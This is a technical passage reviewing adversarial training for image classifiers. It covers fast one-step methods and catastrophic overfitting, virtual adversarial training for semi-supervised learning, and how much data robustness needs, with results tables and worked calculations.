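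In April 2026, LAS-AT's best entry ranked 43rd of 99 on the leaderboard, though it was only half a point below the best model trained without extra images. The leading model was trained on ordinary PGD attacks. Larger networks and synthetic images have raised robust accuracy far more than any learned attacker on the list.

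## Can the attacks be made cheaper without losing the protection?

Ten-step PGD training needs eleven gradient computations per update, while ordinary training needs one. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report that seven-step PGD training of a wide CIFAR-10 network took 5,418 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training. Other groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs for adversarial training on ImageNet.

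### One backward pass for two gradients

The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also deliver the one for the pixels with almost no extra work. "Free" training uses both gradients:

1. Take a batch of pictures x and keep the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch.
2. Run the network on x + δ and compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels in one backward pass.
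3. Move the weights to lower the loss.
4. Add ε · sign(pixel gradient) to δ and cut the result back to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the same batch, m times in all, then take the next batch.

Each backward pass gives only one attack step, so training has to repeat each batch m times. To keep the total work constant, it cycles through the dataset only 1/m as many times. The attack is always slightly out of date because each pixel gradient is computed with the weights from before the latest update.

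With m = 8, training took 785 minutes. The network classified 85.96% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 46.33% under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts. The network trained with seven-step PGD scored 87.25% and 45.53% on the same tests. With fewer repeats (m = 2), accuracy under the same attack was only 33.41%.

### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training works because its attacks don't start from the clean picture. They went back to FGSM and added a random start:

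1. Draw every entry of δ at random between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the pixel gradient at x + δ and add α · sign(gradient) to δ, with α = 1.25ε.
3. Cut δ back to the budget.
4. Update the weights on x + δ.

This method takes two gradient computations per update, twice as many as free training, but it needs far fewer updates. Wong and colleagues timed all three methods on an 18-layer network, each with half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, until each reached 45% accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

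| Training | Gradient computations per update | Passes through the data | Gradient computations per picture | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 80, counting repeats | 80 | 17.4 |
| One step, random start | 2 | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |

The times closely follow the number of gradient computations. The original PGD code, with its larger network, took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the drop from days to minutes therefore came from the smaller network and the general speed-ups, and the faster attack cut the time by a factor of less than three.

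Wong and colleagues' results don't fully support their claim that their method is as effective as PGD training. With longer training, the one-step network reached 46.06% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% in 69 minutes. The two methods were nearly equal on MNIST, where the exactly computed robust accuracy of small networks at a budget of 0.1 was 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD.

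The method is also sensitive to its settings. With a step size of 16/255, accuracy under PGD was 0.00%, as in plain FGSM training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes fairly robust at first, then quickly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD, while its accuracy against one-step attacks stays high. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded it in an FGSM run on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this failure from robust overfitting, in which robustness declines gradually.

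Monitoring clean accuracy does not reveal catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of an FGSM run every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

Wong and colleagues suggest running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each pass through the data and stopping training when accuracy under the attack collapses. This preserves some robustness, but training ends early, and their FGSM run finished with 38.86% accuracy under PGD and only 71.14% on clean images. The attack also needs to be strong enough to detect the collapse. In Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse because of gradient masking.

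### How a curved loss defeats a single step

FGSM assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the edge of the budget. Suppose instead that moving every pixel value t steps of 1/255 in the FGSM direction gives a loss of

ℓ(t) = 0.2 + 0.8t − 0.1t²

The slope at t = 0 is 0.8, so the straight-line approximation predicts a loss of 6.6 at t = 8. The true loss there is 0.2, the same as for the clean picture, and the correct label still has a probability of 82%. At t = 4, the loss is 1.8 and the probability is only 17%. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches this peak in two steps and stays there because the slope is zero, while FGSM jumps past it to t = 8.

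The program then trains on a picture that the network already classifies easily, so the training does not lower the peak. In effect, the program is training on clean pictures again, which fits the rise in clean accuracy.

Tests on collapsed networks support this account. In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues attacked a collapsed network trained at 8/255 with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network tend to lie inside the budget, while those against a robust network lie near the budget's edge. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, with the one-step perturbation as the trigger.

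Wong and colleagues thought a random start helps because it makes the perturbations more varied, whereas plain FGSM moves every value by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on ten-step PGD attacks with every value pushed to +ε or −ε at the end. Accuracy against PGD attacks was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so varied perturbation sizes aren't necessary if the search is good.

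They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. The start and the step partly cancel, so at a budget of 8/255 the typical change per value is about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did almost as well as the random start, at 45.35% against 45.60%, while FGSM with the full step reached 36.35% even when stopped early. In the example above, a step of 7 gives a loss of 0.9 instead of 0.2. But a slightly shorter step only delays the failure until the budget is larger. Training with a random start worked up to 9/255 and gave 0% at 10/255.

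### Penalising gradients that disagree

A single step works well if the gradient points in nearly the same direction throughout the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure this with gradient alignment, the average of

cos(∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η))

where η is random noise within the budget. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass.

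A network with just one layer and four filters also collapsed. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so they looked for a more general remedy.

GradAlign adds a penalty of λ(1 − alignment) to the FGSM training loss, where λ sets the penalty's weight. On CIFAR-10 it prevented collapse at every budget up to 16/255, and at 24/255 and 32/255. Training for 200 passes didn't bring the collapse back. Clean accuracy matched ten-step PGD training.

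GradAlign's penalty contains a gradient, so updating the weights requires differentiating through that gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that GradAlign took 3.02 hours on an 18-layer network, while ten-step PGD took 2.34 hours. PGD training was also more robust under AutoAttack, at 48.33% against 45.75%. GradAlign prevents the collapse, but it may not save any time over PGD.

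Teymourian and colleagues found a way to detect the same curvature with almost no extra computation. One-step training already computes the pixel gradient at the starting point, and the weight update can supply the gradient at the altered picture. In one FGSM run, the cosine between these two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under PGD visibly diverged from accuracy under FGSM. Their training method, SORA, compares the slopes at the two points and shortens the next steps when the slope has dropped. It also draws a random step length for each pixel value. They report that SORA prevented collapse across datasets and architectures with the same settings.

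### Changing the loss or delaying the attacks

You and Lee leave the attack alone and change what the network learns from it. Let z be the network's scores for the clean picture, z′ its scores for the altered one, and p the clean probabilities. Let y be a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and its curvature never exceeds 1/2, which gives a quadratic upper bound:

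ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + (z′ − z) · (p − y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

Training minimises the right-hand side. If an attack changes the scores from (2, 0) to (0, 1), with the first label correct, the loss is 1.31 and the bound is 1.73. The last term accounts for 1.25 of the bound, so the network learns mainly to keep its scores stable. The bound applies only to the perturbation the attack found, so it gives no guarantee against others.

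N-FGSM is a one-step method that uses stronger starting noise and does not clip the perturbation back to the budget. The new loss raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 45.17% to 47.00% and its training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. The loss also raised the accuracy of ten-step PGD training from 48.33% to 49.91%, so the gap between the two methods hardly changed. But it lowered the accuracy of Wong's random-start method from 43.34% to 38.48%.

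A simpler way to save time is to leave out the attacks at first. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary training for the first 20 of 100 passes and multi-step PGD for the rest. This cut training time by about 17%, close to the most that skipping a fifth of the attacks can save. Clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, and AutoAttack accuracy stayed at 36.2%. The baseline was weak, 12 points below You and Lee's PGD training, so the result may not carry over to well-tuned training. When ordinary training was used for half the passes, robustness fell by more than three points.

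### Resetting the weights

Pan's explanation for the collapse is that the training loss barely changes when the network loses robustness, so minimizing it does almost nothing to restore robustness. In the FGSM run, a running average of recent weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD while the current weights collapsed. Pan then blended the two sets of weights in different proportions. Between the averaged and the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77%.

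The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out pictures drops more than eight points below its best. This doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. Pan combined the resets with a one-step method that penalises differences between the scores for clean and altered pictures. This method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none with them.

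These are the AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255. Pan took the figures for the other methods from an existing benchmark. LIET was the strongest earlier fast method on average. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
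| One step, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

Pan's one-step method took 1.05 hours, and PGD took about two. PGD with averaged weights is the fairer baseline, and Pan's method matches or slightly beats it. But Pan's method has extra loss terms that this baseline lacks, and You and Lee's results suggest that such terms can help PGD too.

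Four runs without a collapse are also limited evidence that the safeguard works, since Pan calculates that they are compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. On one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%, and a threshold of ten led to 7.94%. No resets occurred on the two harder datasets, where the gains come from the loss terms.

### Which budgets one step can handle

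On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared performed almost equally well up to 6/255. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, this held up to 4/255. You and Lee's AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 show how the gap widens at larger budgets:

| Budget | One step, random start | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 67.42% | 68.03% |
| 8/255 | 43.34% | 48.35% |
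| 12/255 | 25.79% | 34.81% |
| 16/255 | 12.94% | 24.48% |

In the same comparison, N-FGSM scores ten points higher than PGD training at 16/255. That figure needs confirmation, because the paper gives two different accuracies for N-FGSM at 8/255, 45.17% and 48.98%. Pan's results, the best evidence that one-step training can match PGD at 8/255, don't cover larger perturbation budgets.

On ImageNet, the shortfall appears at a smaller budget. In Wong and colleagues' tests at 2/255, one-step training with a random start reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD and free training reached 43.3%, but one-step training took 12 hours instead of 52. At 4/255, one-step training reached 30.2% and free training 31.1%. In Shafahi and colleagues' tests at 4/255, training with two PGD steps reached 36.3%, 4.5 points more than free training, but took about three and a half times as long.

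## How can an attacker help when most examples have no labels?

A model makes a prediction even for an unlabelled picture, so an attacker can look for the small change to the picture that alters this prediction most. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) penalises the model for how much the prediction changes. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced VAT in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and extended it in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They wanted higher accuracy on unaltered pictures from few labels, rather than resistance to attacks.

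### Keeping the boundary away from the data

Unlabelled pictures show a model where the data lie, though not which class each picture belongs to. VAT assumes that pictures of one class form dense regions, with emptier space between the classes. The decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, should then run through the emptier space. Qi and Luo (2019) state this principle in *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era*, a survey of learning from few labels.

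If the decision boundary cuts through a dense region, many points lie close to it, and a small change to any of them can alter its prediction. When training penalises these unstable predictions, it can reduce the total penalty by moving the boundary to a place with fewer points nearby. The few labelled examples then determine which label each region gets.

Miyato and colleagues demonstrated this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points on a plane. Early in training, the boundary ran through the data, so the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster. The penalty was highest at those points, and the boundary gradually moved off them. The method can't help in the same way if the classes overlap, or if a class consists of two separate clusters and only one of them contains labelled points.

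### The largest change in a prediction

VAT measures the change in a prediction with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If a model gives the labels probabilities p₁, p₂, … before the change and q₁, q₂, … after it, the divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

It is zero if the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. A change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), for example, gives 0.23. The penalty for an input x is the largest divergence that a perturbation r within the budget can cause:

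V(x; θ) = max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of KL( p(x; θ̂) ‖ p(x + r; θ) )

Here p(x; θ) is the model's list of probabilities and θ̂ is a copy of the current weights that the update treats as fixed. The clean prediction thus takes the place of the missing label, which is why the method is called "virtual". The full training loss is

average of ℓ(x, y; θ) over labelled examples + α · average of V(x; θ) over all examples

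Without the fixed copy, the model could reduce the penalty by changing its clean predictions. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used the same divergence with a stronger attack. When they let the clean predictions on unlabelled pictures change freely, the network learned to give every class the same probability on those pictures, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance.

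### Why one gradient isn't enough

A single gradient at the clean input, as in FGSM, gives the attacker no direction here. At r = 0 the two predictions are the same, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero.

The next term of the approximation does contain a direction. For small r,

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to r. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. If r has components c₁, c₂, … along the eigenvectors, then

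rᵀHr = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

The squared components of the perturbation can sum to at most ε², so the attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, called the dominant eigenvector. The penalty is then about ½ε²λ₁, so doubling a small ε has about the same effect as multiplying α by four. Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 in their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε.

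For a CIFAR-10 picture, H has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or more than nine million, and finding its eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of 3,072. VAT avoids computing H. It uses power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by H over and over, so that the component with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest. A finite difference, the change in the gradient over a tiny distance, supplies each product. One update runs as follows:

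1. Draw a random direction d of length 1 for each input.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence with respect to r at r = ξd, where ξ is tiny (10⁻⁶ in the experiments). Because the gradient at r = 0 is zero, the result is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale this gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if desired, K times in all, and set r = εd.
5. Hold r and the clean prediction fixed, compute the gradient of the full training loss with respect to the weights, and update them.

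This takes K + 2 backward passes, because the labelled loss and the penalty need one each. With K = 1, that is three, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. Like PGD training, step 5 ignores how r depends on the weights. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues tried to include this dependence, but its derivative was so volatile that the penalty no longer worked well.

### One step in two dimensions

Take a classifier with two inputs and two labels. Its score is 2x₁ + x₂, and the logistic function turns the score into the probability of the first label. At x = (0, 0) this probability is p = 0.5. If q is the probability at x + r, the gradient of the divergence is

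(q − p) · (2, 1)

which is zero at r = 0, as expected. Suppose the random direction is d = (0.6, −0.8), and let ξ be 0.01 to keep the numbers readable. Moving by ξd raises the score by 0.01 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.004 and the probability to 0.501. The gradient there is (0.002, 0.001), and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.894, 0.447). This is exactly the direction of the weights, the one in which the score changes fastest.

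With a budget of 0.5, the perturbation is (0.447, 0.224). It raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.75, which gives a divergence of 0.149, close to the quadratic approximation of 0.156. A step of the same length in the original random direction gives a divergence of only 0.005.

One iteration is exact here because H has a single nonzero eigenvalue. With ten labels, H can have up to nine, so one iteration only approximates the best direction. But the approximation can be good even if the eigenvalues are close. If the nonzero eigenvalues are 2 and 1 and the random start has equal components along both directions, one iteration reaches 90% of the largest value of rᵀHr.

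The approximation can't distinguish r from −r, because both give the same value of rᵀHr, so the random start determines which one the attack finds. This makes no difference in the example, since both labels are equally likely. But if the first label has a probability of 0.9, a step towards the boundary gives a divergence of 0.075, while the opposite step gives 0.042 and makes the model more confident. About half of the random starts lead to this weaker perturbation. Uesato and colleagues describe a similar problem with multi-step attacks on the divergence. They got better results by attacking the label that the model predicted.

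### What VAT gained from unlabelled pictures

In 2015, Miyato and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 100 labelled digits and 58,900 unlabelled ones. Its test error was 2.33%, compared with 21.98% for the same network trained on the labelled digits alone. With 1,000 labels, the error fell from 7.25% to 1.36%.

The experiments of 2017 included a direct test of the attacker's contribution. Random perturbation training uses the same penalty but leaves out the power iteration, so r points in a random direction. These are the test errors without data augmentation:

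| Data and number of labels | Random perturbations | VAT | VAT, larger network | Larger network, with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% | – | – |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% | – | – |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% | 5.77% | 4.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% | 14.18% | 13.15% |

VAT did better in every comparison, with the largest gap on MNIST with 100 labels. The eigenvalues may explain why. A small random perturbation causes an average divergence of ½ε² times the mean eigenvalue, while the adversarial one causes ½ε² times the largest. If at most nine of 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero, the largest is at least 341 times the mean.

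Random perturbations also make the training gradients noisier, which could have explained the difference by itself. To check this, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients over nine random perturbations per update on MNIST, which reduced the noise early in training to VAT's level, and tuned the weight of the penalty. Random perturbations still did worse than VAT. More power iterations did not lower VAT's error on CIFAR-10, which was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four.

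The last column adds entropy minimisation, a penalty of −Σ pₖ log pₖ on every prediction. The penalty is 0.69 for an even split between two labels and 0.33 for a split of 90 to 10, so it favours confident predictions. It penalises a model that gives every label the same probability everywhere, which VAT's own penalty does not, because such a model's predictions are perfectly stable. With shifted and mirrored copies of the training pictures as well, VAT with entropy minimisation had error rates of 3.86% on SVHN and 10.55% on CIFAR-10, lower than the published results that Miyato and colleagues compared it with.

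VAT also helps when every example has a label. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, it lowered the error from 6.67% to 5.81%, while random perturbations lowered it only to 6.30%. On the full MNIST set, the error was 0.64% with VAT, 0.71% with ordinary adversarial training under an l2 budget, and 1.11% with neither.

### The same test for every method

Published results for semi-supervised methods came from different networks and training settings, and researchers often spent little effort on the baseline without unlabelled data. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) compared the methods under equal conditions, with the same 28-layer network and 1,000 tuning trials for each.

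| Method | What it does with unlabelled pictures | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | ignores them | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labelling | uses confident predictions as labels | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-Model | compares two randomly altered runs | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | compares with a network of averaged weights | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | compares with a perturbed picture | 13.86% | 5.63% |
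| VAT with entropy term | as VAT, and rewards confidence | 13.13% | 5.35% |

VAT performed best, with a clear lead on CIFAR-10 and almost none over Mean Teacher on SVHN. But unlabelled data generally helped less than earlier papers had suggested. On CIFAR-10, an earlier paper had reported that the Π-Model cut error from 34.85% to 12.36%. In the controlled test, it cut error only from 20.26% to 16.37%, mostly because the baseline was much better.

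Other methods matched VAT without any unlabelled pictures. A larger network with strong regularisation reached 13.4% error when trained on only the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Training the standard network on ImageNet first and then on those 4,000 pictures gave 12.09%, or 12.91% after the researchers removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's. Training on ImageNet first didn't work convincingly for SVHN, whose house numbers don't look like ImageNet photographs.

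Benchmarks also usually make unlabelled data by deleting labels, which guarantees that every unlabelled picture belongs to a class the model is learning. Oliver and colleagues tested the methods without this guarantee. They trained networks to tell six kinds of animal apart, with 400 labelled pictures of each, and took the unlabelled pictures from four CIFAR-10 classes, some or all of which weren't among the six. Every method's error rose as the share of outside classes grew, and adding such pictures could give a higher error than using no unlabelled data. VAT carries this risk because it assumes that the boundary between classes should avoid dense regions of data. Moving the boundary away from a dense region of trucks doesn't help to separate cats from dogs, and the entropy term rewards the model for confidently calling a truck a horse. Retuning the methods for this test might have reduced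 the error, but the researchers didn't try it.

Tuning VAT also takes labels. It needed an ε of 6 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on SVHN, probably because the datasets were scaled differently, and the researchers chose these values using thousands of extra labelled pictures. The SVHN validation set had about 7,000, seven times as many as the training set. Someone with only 1,000 labels in total would have to choose ε using far fewer. Oliver and colleagues estimate that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled examples.

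### Better perturbations than noise

VAT smooths predictions only within a distance ε of each picture. Two pictures of the same horse, one shifted by a few pixels, can be much further apart than that. A larger ε doesn't solve the problem, because the attack may then change the picture so much that it no longer belongs to its class. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Suzuki and Sato, 2020) therefore lets the attacker add noise and also apply transformations that should preserve the class, such as shifting, rotating or stretching the picture. It finds the worst transformation with the same power iteration as VAT.

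In the setting of Oliver and colleagues, the method reached an error of 11.26% on CIFAR-10 and 2.86% on SVHN, compared with 13.68% and 5.32% for VAT with the entropy term. Choosing the transformations at random gave 12.71% and 6.06%, so searching for the worst case helped. With only 250 labels on CIFAR-10, the method's error was 36.31%, compared with 50.20% for the best older method.

MixMatch, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, among other techniques, did even better on CIFAR-10. Suzuki and Sato reported that their method matched or beat it on SVHN in most cases, though differences in how MixMatch was evaluated may have favoured MixMatch. MixMatch uses no adversarial search, so by 2020 the best results on CIFAR-10 no longer depended on an attacker.

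Other methods also train against the worst case but change what the attacker controls. According to *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021), virtual adversarial dropout looks for the most harmful set of units to switch off, and another method perturbs the network's weights and connections. *MaxMatch* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) creates several augmented copies of each unlabelled picture and trains on the copy whose prediction differs most from the original's. This method needs no gradient with respect to the pixels, and there is a bound on its error on new data.

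VAT is now used mainly as one term in larger methods, often for data other than photographs. *CPDA* (2026) adapts a time-series classifier to a new, unlabelled data source, and uses VAT to limit the harm from wrong guesses at the missing labels. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) applies the same Hessian argument to radio signals. Supervised adversarial training now also uses the idea. TRADES uses the same divergence on labelled pictures, and *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) trains a network so that its predictions under attack match an averaged network's predictions on clean pictures.

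### Stable predictions under a weak attack

VAT trains a model to withstand perturbations, but that does not make it a defence. Miyato and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 network misclassified far fewer perturbed pictures than one trained without VAT, but they tested it only on virtual adversarial perturbations, the kind it had trained on. They had also chosen ε for accuracy, not to match a realistic attacker. At the best ε for CIFAR-10, the perturbed pictures were "on the verge of total corruption".

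*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows how far accuracy and robustness can diverge. It trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, attacking labelled pictures through their labels and unlabelled ones through the model's own predictions. With one attack step, this is close to VAT. The robust figures are accuracies under seven-step PGD:

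| Training | Clean, 5,000 labels | Robust, 5,000 labels | Clean, 10,000 labels | Robust, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures only, 7 steps | 60.57% | 30.54% | 73.79% | 37.48% |
| With unlabelled pictures, 1 step | 67.14% | 0.12% | 78.64% | 2.27% |
| With unlabelled pictures, 7 steps | 60.46% | 33.54% | 73.35% | 42.48% |

The one-step version had the best clean accuracy and almost no robustness, the same pattern as in FGSM training.

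Uesato and colleagues got a less extreme result when they adapted VAT to an l-infinity budget by replacing the power iteration with one FGSM step. Under a 20-step attack on CIFAR-10, their version was about 6.5 points more accurate than training without unlabelled pictures. Using ten PGD steps instead of one added another 6.4 points, but only 1.6 on SVHN. The two studies may disagree because the first also used a single step on the labelled pictures, while Uesato and colleagues seem to have always used ten on those. Their 20-step attack was also weak, since a stronger one lowered the measured accuracy of their strongest network by another seven points.

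## How much data does robustness need, and can unlabelled or synthetic data supply it?

An adversarially trained network can withstand almost every attack on its training pictures and still fail against attacks on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it fitted the attacked training pictures almost perfectly. Its accuracy was about 87% on clean test pictures but only 47% on attacked ones. On MNIST, the same kind of training left only a small gap between accuracy on attacked training pictures and attacked test pictures. The researchers suspected that robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, and proved this for a simple kind of artificial data.

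### One example or many

In their Gaussian model, an example is a list of d numbers. A coin toss picks the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the example is then

x = yθ + noise

Here θ is a list of d numbers that the learner doesn't know. Its Euclidean length is √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The noise in each entry is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, which is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

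Under these conditions, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier with weights w = y₁x₁, where x₁ is the example and y₁ its label, misclassifies at most 1% of new examples with high probability. To keep the error at 1% under an l-infinity attack with a budget ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, the learner can average yᵢxᵢ over n examples, where n is at least a constant times ε²√d. For smaller budgets, one example is again enough.

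A calculation shows where the square root comes from. Let d = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every entry of θ be +1 or −1. If the weights w come from one example, the score of a new example labelled +1 averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so errors are very rare. An attacker with budget ε can lower that score by ε‖w‖₁. The entries of w are mostly noise and have an average absolute value of about 4.1, so a budget of 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,200, and about half of all new examples are misclassified.

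Averaging four examples halves the noise in w, so the attack lowers the score by only 5,400 and the error under attack falls to about 0.03%. But if d rises to 160,000 and σ to 10, the largest value the same condition allows, weights from four examples again fail on about half of attacked inputs. With 16 times as many dimensions, robustness requires four times as many examples, but one example is still enough for clean inputs.

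No learning algorithm can avoid this. Schmidt and colleagues draw θ from a standard normal distribution and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). If n is below another constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is barely better than random guessing.

The proof constructs an attack. Let m be the best estimate of θ from the n examples. Judging from those examples alone, new inputs labelled +1 centre on m, and those labelled −1 centre on −m. When n is small, the entries of m are small too. If none exceeds ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract m from every input labelled +1 and add it to every input labelled −1. Both classes then look the same, so no classifier learned from the examples can separate them. The attacker makes the same change to every input in a class and doesn't need to know the classifier.

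The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model of the data, every entry is +1 or −1 and matches a hidden class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need roughly √d examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each entry to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues learned filters that do something similar. When Schmidt's team built such filters into a network, the network needed far fewer MNIST digits to become robust. The filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values are not mostly near the two extremes.

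Real photographs don't follow either model, but the experiments also suggest that robust accuracy needs more data than clean accuracy. SVHN has more than 600,000 training pictures, and as the researchers used more of them, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for both kinds of artificial data, extra examples can widen the gap in clean error between a robust classifier and an ordinary one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that extra examples can even reduce a robust model's accuracy on clean inputs.

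### Training for too long

With a fixed set of pictures, longer training can reduce robustness. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout training. After 100 passes through the data, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD jumped to 56.8% shortly afterwards, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, test accuracy usually keeps improving as training continues.

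The same happened on other datasets:

| Data | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy was highest. Rice and colleagues found that point using 1,000 images set aside from the training data. With this method, an 18-layer network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they chose the point using the test set.

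Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress by newer methods since 2017. Plain PGD training, stopped early, reached 57.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack, slightly above the 56.6% that the TRADES paper had reported with the same architecture and attack. The TRADES result depended on early stopping too, since continued training lowered it to 49.4%.

Penalizing large weights, masking parts of the pictures and blending pairs of pictures did no better than early stopping. Larger networks reached higher peak robustness but still lost robustness with further training. The only addition that clearly helped was 500,000 pictures without human labels. With early stopping, they raised the 18-layer network's robust accuracy to 59.8%.

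In theory, this kind of overfitting isn't inevitable. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer on artificial data in which one patch of each input carries the class and the others are noise. If the signal is strong enough for the number of examples and the attack budget is moderate, the network can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still withstand attacks on new data. This seems harder to achieve on photographs with an attack budget of 8/255.

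### Attacking the weights as well

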